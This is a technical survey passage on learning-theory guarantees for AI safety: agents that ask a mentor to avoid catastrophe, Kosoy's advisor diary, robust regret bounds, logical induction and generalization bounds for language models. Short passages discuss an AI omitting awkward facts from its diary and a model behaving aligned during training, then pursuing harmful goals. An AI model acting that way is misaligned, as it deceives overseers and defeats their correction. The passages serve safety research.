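The agents described so far keep probabilities over whole worlds, which is rarely practical. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of similarity instead. At each step the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances and learns only what the mentor does when asked.

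The main assumption is local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action for one input is applied to another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. For example, the action a doctor would take for a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1-millimeter spot.

That isn't enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is always safe. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges. The safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in another, so an agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong half the time in the rest. If the constant in the assumption is 1, a wrong guess adds an average 0.0025 percent risk of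 catastrophe. Over a million inputs, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 4 in a million, while the mentor always avoids it. Plaut and colleagues proved in general that if the share of steps at which an agent asks goes to zero, then in the worst case the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

They rule out such cases by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were permanent. The agent runs such a learner to predict the mentor's action. It follows the prediction only if the mentor has taken the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and otherwise asks the mentor. The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity test limits how dangerous each one can be. Over T steps, with inputs described by n numbers, the added chance of catastrophe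 falls as T^(−1/(2n + 1)) and the share of steps at which the agent asks falls as T^(−1/(4n + 2)), ignoring constants and logarithms.

For a million steps and n = 1, these formulas give an added chance of 1 percent and a question at one step in ten. With n = 10, they give an added chance of 52 percent and a question at 72 percent of steps, and questions don't fall to one step in ten until 10⁴² steps. Few real situations can be described by ten numbers, so the guarantee is mainly evidence that this kind of learning is possible.

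The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with traps while asking for help less and less often. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that it can, even with infinitely many states, in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, each following its own path, so if the agent falls into a trap early, the regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards.

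Much the same algorithm works. The agent never observes the chances of catastrophe, so its behavior doesn't depend on them, and its safety guarantee holds for every set of chances that satisfies the assumptions. The proof uses chances that represent the probabilities of moving to particular states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor on all of these must end up in much the same states and so earn much the same reward. The new version asks the mentor less often, but with n = 10 it still takes about 10²² steps before it asks on only one step in ten.

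Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one doesn't need a list of possible worlds. But it is only guaranteed to match its mentor, while hers approaches the best policy even with a mediocre advisor. Plaut and colleagues describe her regret bound as growing linearly with the number of states, but the bound she published contains the number of hypotheses instead.

### Situations the advisor would never have created

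All of these designs ask the human what to do, which demands less of the human than judging whether the AI's plan is safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person might never stumble into a complicated, dangerous sequence of actions, but still fail to see the danger if an AI proposed it. However, the human still has to act well in situations that the AI has brought about. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap from any state, including states the advisor would never have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise note that each of their mentors starts from whatever situation earlier policies have left.

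A reader of Kosoy's 2018 essay objected that an advisor could meet such a requirement only by understanding a great deal about how the AI makes decisions. Kosoy agreed that the problem was real and described it more precisely. What people do next depends on their plans as well as on what has happened so far. If an AI imitates an advisor perfectly for a week and then hands over control, the advisor is left with a half-finished project without knowing the reasoning behind it, and may make a mistake they would never have made in a project of their own.

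Her solution is to have the advisor keep a diary, writing down as much of their reasoning as possible while in control. The diary counts as part of the environment, so an AI that may only do what the advisor might have done must also keep a diary that the advisor could have written. When the AI hands control to the advisor, the advisor can read why the project has reached this point. Kosoy would also build in the assumption that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world.

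The reader was still concerned that an AI might build a nuclear reactor while its advisor had no idea how reactors work. The AI could explain the plan in the diary first, but the reader thought the diary would then just be another name for transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison, but said that in her approach designers wouldn't have to add transparency by a separate technique, because the advisor wouldn't build a reactor without having seen an explanation of reactors, so the AI wouldn't either.

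This works only as well as the advisor's own diary would. If the advisor sometimes leaves out awkward facts, the AI can leave them out too without breaking the rule, and it can choose when. The rule also limits the AI to plans that a person could have thought of and explained, which excludes much of what people might want a more capable AI for. Kosoy hoped to analyze the idea formally, but her 2019 theorem doesn't include a diary, and its guarantee still depends on an advisor who acts safely in every state the AI can reach.

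## Guarantees when the true world is outside the agent's hypotheses

Kosoy's 2019 theorem and most of the other bounds described so far assume the realizable setting, in which the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. This assumption is false for an agent in the physical world.

One reason the true world can fall outside the agent's hypotheses is its complexity. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact model of the world as an MDP would need an astronomical number of states, and that simulating physics exactly takes far more computation than any agent can perform. The other reason is that the agent is part of the world. It may have to predict its own hardware, changes to its own code and what others expect of it, and it can't hold a complete model of something that contains it. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about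 Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that the same limit applies between agents. If a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, then Bob can't have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would have to include a perfect model of Bob himself.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner doesn't always need to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a hidden rule assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The number is either always the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to each other, or always the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can identify the rule by asking for the number for ten points that are all joined, which is 10 under the first rule and 1 under the second. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses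 that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. An agent that has to act would also need to work out what the true rule implies for its next decision, which is still as hard as before.

The harm a false hypothesis class does depends on how it is false. Gelb describes a learner that assumes it is watching a biased coin and at first considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If heads and tails alternate, the forecast settles near one half, which is the best any fixed bias can do. But suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven flips, the learner puts the probability of heads at 2/3, and the next eight flips are all tails. If it always bets on the likelier side, it is wrong for about the first third of every long run, no matter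 how much data it has seen.

### Regret that grows with the error

An agnostic bound is a regret bound that still holds when every hypothesis is false, but gets weaker as the hypotheses get worse. Let R(T) be the regret bound over T steps when the truth is in the class. Suppose that for some hypothesis in the class, every policy's average reward per step is within ε of what the policy would earn in the real environment. Then

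regret after T steps ≤ R(T) + 2εT,

which is the earlier limit of 2ε for a nearly true hypothesis, added up over T steps.

If the casino's manager adjusts the odds on the two slot machines, but never changes any strategy's average payout by more than 0.01 a round, the bound for explore-then-commit rises from 110 to 310 over 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it rises from 204 to 20,204. The loss from learning becomes negligible per round, but the bound always allows a loss of 0.02 a round because of the false hypotheses. That may be acceptable if ε is small enough.

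ε has to cover every policy, including ones that no sensible agent would follow. Suppose a robot's model of a warehouse predicts rewards to within 0.001 a step on dry floors but is off by 0.5 a step on ice. Some policy drives the robot onto the ice and keeps it there, so ε is 0.5, and the bound allows a loss of 1 per step, which is the most the robot can lose. Appel and Kosoy make the same criticism of existing agnostic bounds for reinforcement learning. These typically require a model that is accurate in every state, but realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions. Most of the bounds also apply only to model-free learners, which estimate how good each action is without predicting what will happen.

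### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Appel and Kosoy use incomplete hypotheses, which can be true, instead of measuring how wrong a complete hypothesis is. In their example, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may react to what it did earlier. A hypothesis M therefore maps each action a to a set M(a) of probability distributions over what happens next. Under M, the environment may pick any distribution in the set each round, and its choice may depend on the whole history. M is true if the environment always picks from the set.

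The benchmark is the best average reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew M and nothing else:

V(M) = max over actions a of the minimum, over distributions p in M(a), of E[reward | p].

Regret over T rounds is then T × V(M) minus the agent's expected total reward, in whichever environment allowed by M makes this difference largest.

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on factors the hypothesis leaves out. The risky action guarantees only 0.2, so V(M) is 0.5. An agent that takes the safe action for 10,000 rounds earns 5,000 in total and has no regret relative to V(M). The guarantee holds even if the risky action would have given 0.9 every round, which would have earned the agent 4,000 more.

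A better guarantee requires a narrower hypothesis, but not all narrowing helps. Lowering the top of the range from 0.9 to 0.7 leaves V(M) unchanged, but raising the bottom from 0.2 to 0.6 raises V(M) to 0.6. The agent doesn't have to know in advance which range is right. Suppose its class contains both the range from 0.2 to 0.9 and the one from 0.6 to 0.9. If the risky action always yields at least 0.6, both hypotheses are true. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis in the class must then earn nearly 0.6 a round, because it has to do about as well as the best guarantee offered by any true hypothesis. If the reward sometimes drops to 0.2, only the wider hypothesis is true, and the agent is guaranteed only about 0.5.

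In an example from Gelb's essay, this caution prevents a loss. A bettor is asked one of two independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so betting would earn 5 cents on average if the question were picked at random. But the person asking can predict both the true answers and the bettor's, and picks a question the bettor will get wrong whenever there is one. The bettor then wins only when right about both questions, a quarter of the time, and loses 47.5 cents on average. An agent whose hypothesis makes no assumption about how the question is chosen refuses to bet, so it wins and loses nothing. If the question was in fact picked by a coin flip, refusing gives up an average of 5 cents a round.

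The benchmark also weakens the link between regret and safety. Like any benchmark weaker than the best policy, it lets gains offset losses, so low regret no longer limits the chance of harm. It can also leave permanent damage uncounted. If the agent offends someone whose help raised the risky action's reward to 0.9, and the reward drops to 0.2 from then on, the agent can still get 0.5 a round and have no regret. A mistake that also took away the 0.5 would make the hypothesis false, because M(a) does not depend on past events.

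### The 2025 regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy chose a modest benchmark, the guaranteed value, because it avoids a problem with the usual one. Researchers who study changing environments usually compare the learner with the best single choice in hindsight. For some MDPs in which the environment can choose among several transition probabilities, regret against that benchmark has a lower bound that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

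Their algorithm forecasts the result of each action and then picks actions that either earn nearly the guaranteed value or help to tell the hypotheses apart. The forecasts come from a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if it is true and the forecast strays outside what it allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can win more than everything, so the forecast can't keep straying from a true hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared errors add up to at most about 12 with 99 percent confidence, over any number of rounds. (The error here is a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1.)

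Another bettor guards against overly optimistic forecasts by profiting whenever forecasts exceed actual rewards. Without it, the agent could keep receiving less than it expected. For example, if a true hypothesis implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis even if the reward is always 0.8.

Appel and Kosoy apply this to two settings. One is robust linear bandits, where linear equations determine which distributions each hypothesis allows. Kosoy's earlier regret bound grew with the square of Z, the dimension of the hypothesis space, while the new one grows in proportion to Z. Both grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so with Z = 10 the new bound guarantees a given average regret in a hundredth as many rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both bounds get much worse when the set of allowed distributions meets the edge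 of the space of probabilities at a shallow angle.

The other setting is an MDP with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, in which the environment can choose each transition from an unknown set. When the total reward in an episode is at most about 1, the regret over T episodes is at most of order

H√(S³AT),

leaving out logarithms. The best earlier bound, rescaled to the same rewards, is of order H(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with S, and it becomes the smaller of the two only when T exceeds S⁷A. With 20 states and 4 actions, that takes about 5 billion episodes. The improvement therefore matters mainly to the theory, as it did with Boone and Zhang's algorithm, and the paper leaves computing cost aside.

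Appel and Kosoy also partly characterize which hypothesis classes an agent can learn. They define a number that measures how much regret an agent can suffer per round while its observations barely distinguish the hypotheses. If this number shrinks fast enough as the observations become more informative, and good forecasts are possible, regret over T rounds grows no faster than T raised to some fixed power below 1. If the number shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

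### Experiments with robust agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this general type and compared it with classical ones. Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, the theory behind such agents. When each of its hypotheses was a single environment, the agent behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

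In the first comparison, one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new values each round. The robust agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees a payout probability of at least 0.4, and its regret against the better machine is at most 0.3 a round. A classical agent that is certain the first machine is better can have a regret of 0.5 a round. But Aryal and colleagues chose classical agents that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and they acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also choose the second machine. The robust agent doesn't learn anything here either, since it keeps playing the second machine however often the first one pays more.

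They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which the environment responds to the agent's policy. The agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a box containing $1. The closed box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is empty otherwise. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 percent of the time, and the agent switched strategy at that point. Since the researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

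The most informative experiment includes a possible catastrophe. The agent chooses between two machines, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a "risky" world, the machine with the higher chance of reward also sometimes causes a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each time the agent plays that machine. The robust agent assigns zero probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents assign it some probability. The Bayesian agents either take the action that looks best or use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and acting on it.

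| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Robust | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
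| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Robust | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, best-looking action | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The robust agent matches a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior in mostly risky worlds, and does far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. But a Bayesian agent doesn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. Once it knows which machine pays better, playing that machine is worth 0.7 − 10q a round and playing the other is worth 0.3, where q is the agent's probability that the world is risky. It therefore avoids the trap whenever q is above 4 percent.

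In mostly safe worlds, the robust agent had a median regret of 39.6, which means it played the worse machine in 99 of 100 rounds. It earned its guaranteed 0.3 a round instead of 0.7, much like the agent that always plays safe in the example above. Whether this is too cautious is part of a wider dispute about worst-case standards. Aryal and colleagues say their regret bounds still grow linearly, so the experiments don't test the sublinear rates that Appel and Kosoy proved. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only stateless problems with few hypotheses.

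### Forecasts without a complete model

Incomplete hypotheses can also support guarantees about predictions alone. Kosoy (2026), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, considers a learner that names a set of possible outcomes each round and then sees which outcome occurs. Writing x for the situation, y for the outcome, α for the learner's set and h(x) for the set that the true hypothesis allows, a prediction is correct if

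y ∈ α ⊆ h(x).

Suppose the learner is predicting the motion of a car. Physics limits how fast the car can accelerate, but doesn't determine what the driver will do. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if it rules out what the car then does, and an underconfidence mistake if it allows something physically impossible. The learner may never notice an underconfidence mistake, because it sees only what happened, not everything that could have happened.

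In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant or can grow in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that this setting also has an intermediate case, where the number grows roughly as √N. The case depends on how many mistakes an adversary could force if the learner saw the full allowed set after every round, and how many it can force when the learner sees only the outcome. If both numbers are finite, the mistakes stay below a constant. If only the first is finite, they grow roughly as √N, and if neither is, they can grow in proportion to N.

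One of Kosoy's examples amounts to an endless row of doors. One door is never locked, and any other may be locked or open on each visit. If the learner saw every outcome allowed on a visit, it would make at most one mistake. It sees only the actual outcome, so it can predict "open or locked" for a door until it has found that door open 100 times and never locked, and then predict "open" until it finds the door locked. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes, all from predicting "open or locked" for the door that is never locked. An adversary can force an overconfidence mistake at another door only by first leaving it open 100 times, so fewer than 100 of those fit in 10,000 rounds. The total is below 200, and by Kosoy's theorem, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

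The theorem still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true, meaning that it never rules out what happens. Kosoy leaves open what a learner can guarantee when no hypothesis meets this condition, and reports that early attempts suggest the classical methods don't work. The theorem also applies only to strict limits without noise, and it doesn't cover which actions to take.

Logical induction doesn't require a true hypothesis. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a forecaster that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires a reasoner to be as sure of every provable statement as of 1 + 1 = 2. The forecaster's probabilities are prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. A shorter account,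 *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), was one inspiration for Appel and Kosoy's betting market.

Let G(n, w) be a trader's net worth after n days if the true statements are those in w, where w can be any assignment of true and false that the proofs found so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the forecaster if

G(n, w) ≥ −b for some fixed b and all n and w, but G(n, w) has no upper limit.

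A logical inductor is a forecaster that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. For example, suppose a forecaster prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and its profit then grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor can't make this error forever. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all the efficient traders into a weighted mixture and setting each day's prices so that the mixture gains almost nothing. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

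The criterion doesn't limit how long learning takes. A trader's gains may be enormous as long as they are finite, so a logical inductor can give absurd prices for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day by which its price will rise above 99 percent and stay there. The same is true for every other level below 100 percent. With such a function, a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible.

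The logical induction criterion also does not cover actions. An agent could use a logical inductor's prices to make decisions, but it would need a separate decision rule, and the criterion does not bound that agent's regret. A logical inductor can make a bad forecast before an irreversible decision, because a single bad forecast gives traders only a finite profit.

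## From an idealized learner to a feasible algorithm and a neural network

Most of the guarantees described so far limit how much an agent has to observe, but not how long it has to compute. An agent with a rich hypothesis class might need longer than the age of the universe to work out its next action. Kosoy approaches this in stages, asking what an agent could learn first with unlimited computing power, then with an algorithm she calls weakly feasible, and finally with a strongly feasible one.

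### Weak and strong feasibility

A weakly feasible algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of hypotheses, while a strongly feasible one runs in time polynomial in the length of their descriptions. The gap between them is exponential, because n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ hypotheses. If each description is 100 bits long, an algorithm that looks at every hypothesis once must check about 10³⁰ of them, which would take 40,000 years at a billion billion per second. An algorithm that needs n³ steps would finish in a million steps.

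Posterior sampling, another name for Thompson sampling, is weakly feasible because it keeps a separate probability for each hypothesis. The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues is strongly feasible in its own setting. It estimates the effects of each action in each state instead of listing the possible MDPs, so its running time depends on the number of states and actions. But a world of 100 objects with ten possible conditions each has 10¹⁰⁰ states, even if a page of rules describes it completely. A practical learner would have to use those rules. In its learning-theory agenda, AISI asks for a prior that favors simple hypotheses and lets a computer find the best plan in time polynomial in the description length.

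Kosoy points out that some hypothesis classes, such as all short programs that run within a fixed polynomial time, are too rich for any feasible algorithm to learn. Cryptography suggests why. A short program with a 128-bit secret key, such as a stream cipher, can produce bits that, under standard assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from coin flips. A feasible algorithm that learned to predict the output of every such program would break the cipher.

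Other short hypotheses take a long time to learn however fast the agent computes. In Kosoy's example, the agent types a password into a terminal that gives a reward if the password is right and lets the agent try again if it is wrong. If the password has 40 binary digits, there is no trap, an agent that knew the password could always reach the reward within about 80 steps, and the description of this world is little longer than the password. Yet the learner has to try about 550 billion passwords on average. So no regret bound that grows only polynomially with the diameter and the description length can hold for a class that contains such worlds. Kosoy proposes measuring the random part of a description, such as the password, separately from the structured part, such as the rules of the terminal.

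### Planning when mistakes are permanent

When traps are possible, even weak feasibility is unattainable in general, because, as Kosoy notes, approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard. This holds even with a few hypotheses that each describe a small world without randomness. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also give fast solutions to many other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

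To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose an agent has to start a machine by setting 50 switches, one after another, up or down. The machine is one of 200 equally likely types. For each type, only three switches matter, and each of them has a correct position. The machine starts as soon as the agent sets one of the three correctly. If the agent sets all 50 switches and gets all three wrong, the machine burns out.

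Planning for any one type is easy, since the agent only has to get one switch right. But the agent doesn't know the type, and it learns nothing useful before the machine starts or burns out. So its plan is a list of 50 switch positions, and the best plan is the one that starts the most types. There are about 10¹⁵ possible plans. Deciding whether any of them starts all 200 types is an instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Setting the switches by coin flips starts seven eighths of the types on average, and doing noticeably better is NP-hard in general, even when a perfect plan exists.

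If the agent could reset the machine instead of burning it out, the problem would disappear. It could try any plan and, if that failed, reverse every switch. A type that didn't start had all three of its switches in the wrong position, so the second attempt would be certain to work.

Posterior sampling can do well in worlds without traps because it plans for one hypothesis at a time, which may be easy, and can recover if that hypothesis is wrong. Kosoy's delegating agent can also plan for one hypothesis at a time, even in worlds with traps, because it relies on its advisor for safety. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so realistic problems with traps may be easier, but nobody has yet described a class of them that is both rich and tractable.

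### A robust learner that runs in polynomial time

Hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified add another difficulty, because the agent has to work out the worst case that each one allows. Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds for such hypotheses do not account for computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) identifies a case in which an efficient algorithm achieves low regret.

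In this case, the agent's options x and the possible outcomes y are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of matrices B and C and a vector d, which restrict the average outcome of option x to the set

K(x) = {y in the outcome ball : Cy + Bx + d = 0}.

The environment may choose any distribution whose average lies in this set, and regret has the same benchmark as in Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

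The algorithm maintains an ellipsoid representing its current guess about which combinations of option and outcome are possible. It plays the option with the best guaranteed reward under this guess. If the average outcome falls inside the ellipsoid, the algorithm has earned about as much as it expected. If the average falls outside, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid to include it. Each stretch increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of stretches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T.

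A simple version plays each option for a fixed number of rounds n before checking. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, its regret is n + T/√n, which is lowest when n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are about 10,000 rounds long and the regret is of order 20,000. A better version checks after every round and drops an option as soon as the evidence against the current guess is strong enough. Its regret is of order √T, or about 1,000 for a million rounds, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from the researchers' notes.

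To choose an option, the algorithm has to maximize a quantity that is a minimum over possible outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality, a standard technique in optimization, to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. This leaves a single maximization problem with a few quadratic constraints, which an existing method can solve in polynomial time.

Kosoy and Pathak also require an efficient learner's regret over T rounds to be at most a polynomial in the size of the problem times T raised to a fixed exponent below 1. If regret only had to be sublinear, an agent that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps of computation could play badly for 2¹⁰⁰ rounds while it worked. It would still count as efficient, because its computing time would be polynomial in the number of rounds and its average regret would eventually go to zero.

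Small changes make the problem NP-hard. One is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a natural case, since the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex. The problem also becomes hard if the options form a general polytope, or if the constraints multiply the option, the outcome and the unknown hypothesis together. In each case, finding the best option is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct an example in which finding the best option is easy but learning is still hard. The whole setting is stateless, so the efficient algorithm doesn't cover worlds in which actions have lasting effects.

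### Whether deep learning already has low regret

Deep neural networks learn in far richer domains than this, but no comparable theorem has been proved for them. Kosoy believes that such a theorem exists and that nobody has found it yet. In the comments on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she claims that the Bayesian regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, goes to zero as γ approaches 1, for some natural prior. She says that nobody has yet described the prior or the rate.

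Kosoy argues that no algorithm can learn everything, so one that learns many different things must suit some class of hypotheses. Learning a neural network exactly is intractable in the worst case, yet training works in practice. She thinks the simplest explanation is that there is a class small enough to learn efficiently and rich enough to be useful. Byrnes objected that nobody has a performance guarantee for the human brain or for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Kosoy replied that the purpose of research is to find things nobody has yet.

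The claim depends heavily on what "natural" means. An algorithm that always presses the left button has zero regret for a prior that contains only worlds where left is best. Almost any behavior is optimal for some prior, so the claim becomes testable only when someone describes the prior without referring to the algorithm. That description should predict where networks fail as well as where they succeed.

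Current evidence supports a weaker claim. Many of deep reinforcement learning's successes have been in games and simulators that reset after a failure, so they are evidence about worlds without traps. AISI also notes that training runs with the same architecture can produce different solutions, with some networks memorizing their data and others generalizing. Kosoy could average the regret over such runs, but developers deploy only one of the resulting networks, and its regret could be higher than the average.

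Even if the claim is true, it doesn't give a number for the actual world, because that would require the prior probability of the true environment. Nobody can describe the prior, so nobody can calculate that probability or tell how much weight the prior gives to malign hypotheses.

### Vacuous and non-vacuous bounds

More is provable about a network once its training is over. A generalization bound limits how much worse a trained model does on new examples than on its training examples, if both come from the same distribution. *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a guest lecture by Sham Kakade, presents the classic result, in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. If b bits are enough to specify any model in the class, then with probability 1 − δ over a random sample of m examples,

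error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The bound depends on b because a learner with more models to choose from is more likely to find one that fits the training examples by luck.

For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters trained on a million examples, the last term is about 74, so the bound allows an error rate 7,400 percentage points above the training error. An error rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules nothing out. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of the classical bounds mainly to the huge number of parameters in modern networks.

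In tighter bounds, the complexity penalty covers less than the full list of parameters. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites three steps in the development of these bounds. Dziugaite and Roy computed non-vacuous bounds in 2017 for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Zhou and colleagues did so in 2019 at the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and Lotfi and colleagues did so for large language models in 2024.

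A bound can be non-vacuous and still guarantee little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of internal features that a model uses, which is in the tens of thousands. With 200,000 calibration examples, its bound for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, is 14.84 bits of error per token (a word or piece of a word). The bound is non-vacuous because blind guessing has an error of 15.62 bits, but the measured error is 7.37 bits. The bound guarantees that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of at least about one in 29,000, compared with one in 50,000 for guessing and one in 165 in practice. With 32,000 calibration examples, the bound is vacuous.

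The strongest of these results concerns models that developers have tuned by reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check, such as mathematics problems and programs with tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, take the original language model as given and charge only for the update that tuning makes to it. If C is the size of the compressed update in bits, and the model answers each of m training problems n times, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy on new problems is at least its accuracy on the training problems minus

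(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

Suppose the update takes 200 bits, and the model solves 80 percent of 10,000 training problems, with 100 attempts at each. At 95 percent confidence, the term is 0.096, so the model will solve at least 70 percent of new problems of the same kind. If the update were 14,796 times as large, the term would be about 11, and the bound would be vacuous.

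The factor of 14,796 is the average compression that Zhu and colleagues achieved compared with a standard method. They first train a large update without restrictions. They then train a student to imitate the updated model, using an update with as few as one adjustable number, and round the student's numbers to a limited set of values. The bound's penalty depends only on the size of the final update, so the search for it can be as elaborate as they like. The students kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy of the models they imitated. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above that of the original model, and within 6 to 11 percent of the tuned model's measured accuracy.

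This is a useful guarantee about a real language model, though it applies to the compressed version, not the larger model the student learned from. The proof also requires the original model to be fixed before anyone draws the training problems. This assumption would fail if that model's training data from the internet already included the same problems.

### From the training distribution to deployment

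All these bounds assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Suppose a model behaves badly on a kind of input that makes up one millionth of that distribution. A sample of 10,000 problems has only a 1 percent chance of containing such an input, and the bad behavior can lower average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so the bound remains valid and nearly unchanged. But an attacker who discovers this kind of input can send only inputs of that kind, and then the assumption behind the bound no longer holds.

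AISI points out that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ on other inputs. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, training method and other design choices. In the worst case, a model could behave exactly like an aligned one throughout training and then pursue harmful goals. Training data can't distinguish the two models, so this is the problem of malign hypotheses again.

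A developer who has labeled examples from the new distribution can test the model on them. Zhu and colleagues show that the size of the update then doesn't matter, because the developer didn't use those examples to choose the model. With 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the true accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points below the measured one. But this requires knowing in advance what deployment will look like. Zhu and colleagues leave out tools and environments that change between training and deployment, as they usually do for an agent that acts on the internet.

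Developers can also keep training on the inputs a deployed system receives, which reduces the mismatch. AISI points out that this gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors remain possible. A system that errs in 0.01 percent of cases makes about 100 errors in a million decisions, and in some settings even one error is unacceptable. AISI therefore asks whether theory can limit what a system can do when it errs, and whether developers could do such training on candidate actions before the system takes them. Further training also changes the model, so the original bound no longer covers it. For this reason, AISI asks for a limit on how quickly further training can weaken safety constraints.

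### Reward models and choosing among samples

A similar mismatch arises in the usual training process. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate a language model's answers, and then train the language model to score well on it. This second step changes the kinds of answers the language model gives, so the reward model has to score answers that differ from the ones it was trained on.

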